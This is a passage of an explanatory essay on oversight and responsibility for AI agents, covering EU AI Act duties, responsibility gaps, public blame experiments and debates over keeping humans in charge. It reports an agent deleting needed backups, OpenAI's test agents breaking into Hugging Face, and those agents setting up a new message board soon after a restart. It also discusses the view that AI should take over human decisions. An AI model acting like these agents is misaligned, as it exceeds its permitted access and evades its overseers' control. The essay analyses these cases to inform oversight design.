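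The list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly fully. The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance helps a little with self-control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company could still meet the design requirements while giving its overseer only 20 seconds for each case. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the requirements work only if overseers have the information and powers the law assumes they have.

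These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is August 2028, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, noted that the proposal behind these amendments changed the timing of the duties but not their content.

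The disk-space agent would probably not count as high-risk, because clearing an ordinary company server is not among the listed uses. Article 14 probably would not have applied to OpenAI's tests either, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Both kinds of system can still do serious damage, so a company that supervises only systems classified as high-risk would leave some dangerous ones unsupervised.

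### When nobody seems to be responsible

Suppose the deleted backups held the only copy of some evidence, and the company loses its lawsuit. The administrator asked only for 200 GB of free space. The developer who trained the model did not know this server existed. The agent chose which folder to delete, but it cannot pay damages, and few people think it can deserve blame.

We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and control it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict or control what it will do. He concluded that society has to either stop using such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

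One reply is that people control the decision to run an unpredictable agent. The administrator chose to let an agent delete folders without keeping a copy, and OpenAI chose to run its tests with reduced safeguards. This narrows the gap considerably, but it justifies blaming people only for taking the risk. If the risk looked small at the time, they may deserve little blame relative to the harm.

Courts can also decide who must pay without settling what the software was. Li and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. The administrator's company would have trouble with the same defence if an agent deleted a customer's files.

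### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had too little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

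The administrator who approves the deletion is an obvious candidate for blame, because their name is in the log beside the approval. The log does not record who decided to leave last-access dates out of the prompt, or who gave one person hundreds of requests to approve in an afternoon. The on-call staff of June 27 could end up in a similar position. They decided not to stop the evaluation, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they could have known. If nobody had told them what a colleague's team saw in late May, much of the fault lies in how the company shared information.

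Responsibility gaps and crumple zones both arise when blame does not match control. *Why I Wrote From Assistants to Agents* argues that looking only at the machine or only at the user misses the structure that connects them. The essay proposes asking who or what takes the initiative, how far the agent's decisions extend, who supervises it and who answers for the result. An administrator could settle these points with the company before the first run. The administrator might answer for the limits they set, for example, and the manager who refused to pay for backups might answer for files nobody can restore.

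Spreading responsibility this widely risks letting each person blame the others. A company can reduce that risk by naming one person to answer for each decision and giving them the power to make it.

### How people divide the blame

Public opinion will influence how courts and companies handle these cases. Carro and Lagnado studied it in five experiments with nearly 700 people in the UK and the US, each using a version of their bank-hacking story. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

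In two of the experiments, Carro and Lagnado varied who gave the instruction and who carried it out. The average ratings for blame were:

| What happened | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders the hacking and an AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| A person asks for money and an AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI orders the hacking and a person does it | 87 | 57 |
| An AI asks for money and a person chooses to hack | 94 | about 26 |

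Participants judged people more harshly than AI systems for the same conduct. A person who chose to hack scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI. A person who innocently asked for money scored 50, and an AI about half that. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous and therefore less in control of its actions.

Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company's security tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference between them. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

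Even a change in how the story describes the AI can shift the blame. In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, their average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and their blame fell from 50 to 28, although their conduct was the same. If a company's report on the lost backups describes "the model", "the harness" and "the deletion tool" instead of "the AI", the administrator might therefore look less responsible.

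Participants blamed the user who asked for money less than the AI, so they weren't simply blaming the nearest human. But the stories stated exactly who had chosen what, which is often the main dispute after a real incident. The experiments also measured opinions about a fictional crime, not verdicts, and comparisons between experiments involved different participants. The results are better evidence that how someone tells the story affects blame than of how much blame a real administrator would get.

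### Must some decisions stay with people?

Even with better controls and clearer responsibility, it would remain an open question whether people should hand over some decisions at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow with the control they hand over. Its researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They object mainly to agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints, and prefer systems in which people keep some control. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers reported an attack by some 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people found the alarm was false by checking it against other systems.

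The false alarm supports giving a person the last word when that person has independent evidence and time to use it. It gives less support for relying on an approver who sees only what the agent reports. The paper's main claim is also easier to accept for an agent with no constraints than for the many partly autonomous agents in use, where the question is which constraints to keep.

Li and colleagues offer a more abstract argument, that human judgement is a structural requirement of any AI system meant to serve people. It runs roughly as follows:

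1. To tell whether a system still serves its goal, someone or something has to compare its behaviour with a standard.
2. Some of the information needed for that comparison may lie outside the system's own record, like the tape catalogue in the disk example.
3. No general procedure can determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. Checks therefore have to continue while the system runs.
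4. Machines can carry out many of these checks, but the standard itself needs authorisation.
5. In a system that serves human purposes, that authority comes from people or their institutions. They must therefore keep the power to set and revise the goal.

The mathematical results behind the second and third steps show only that the system needs something outside itself, which could be a sensor or another program. The fifth step introduces the requirement for people, which follows largely from the assumption that the system is there to serve them. Someone who thinks a wiser AI should choose humanity's goals would reject that assumption, and the mathematical results give them no reason to accept it.

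Li and colleagues would still let AI systems make routine decisions and check most of one another's work. People would set goals and give final approval where the rules require a person to answer for the decision, as in some medical and judicial cases. On this view, the administrator could leave every deletion to an agent, as long as people decided which records the company values and could change their minds.

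On a rival view, whoever performs better should decide. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than a doctor or a driver, keeping the person in charge leads to avoidable deaths. Some evidence supports this view, since a person and an AI system working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Sometimes there is also no time to involve a person. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car has to avoid an accident in a fraction of a second, too fast to consult anyone.

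An agent can make fewer errors than people on average and still have a far worse worst case if its errors happen all at once. Suppose administrators at 1,000 companies each do one clean-up, and each has an independent 3% chance of destroying a folder that somebody needs. They will lose about 30 folders in total, and almost never more than 50. An agent with a 1% error rate would lose only ten on average. But if every company runs the same model and its errors coincide completely, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies lose a folder on the same day. Choosing between the administrators and the agent would be much easier if deletions could be reversed.

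Calling an agent "better" also requires a standard. An agent can measurably outperform an administrator at finding unused files. But whether the company should keep a former employee's private photographs depends partly on what it owes that person, and nobody can count the agent's errors without first deciding that. Others hold that some decisions need a human who can answer for them, however well a machine performs, and Davidovic's argument about lethal force draws on concerns of this kind.

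AI company leaders publicly discussed human control of AI in November 2026. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

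Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. These companies compete, so their leaders' statements are better evidence of what they want to be seen to support than of how they will build their systems.

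Amodei's distinction is close to the one Li and colleagues draw between carrying out a goal and setting it. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but many decisions lie in between. The disk-space agent, for example, is completing a task, but if thousands of companies use it, its usual choices will determine which records survive across an economy.

Humans can also stay in charge while leaving some important decisions to machines. OpenAI says it ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems, with no human approval needed. This makes sense because a mistaken halt usually just causes some delay, while waiting for a person can do much more harm. There are exceptions, such as a system that keeps a patient alive.

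In July, OpenAI's staff approved a restart before they understood what the agents had been doing, and the agents had a new message board within about a day. A company could therefore let software stop an agent but require a person to restart it, widen its permissions or change its goal. On the shared server, a hook could halt the clean-up at the first sign of trouble, and only the administrator could let it continue. The administrator might face that decision a few times a month, which would leave time to find out what went wrong before deciding.
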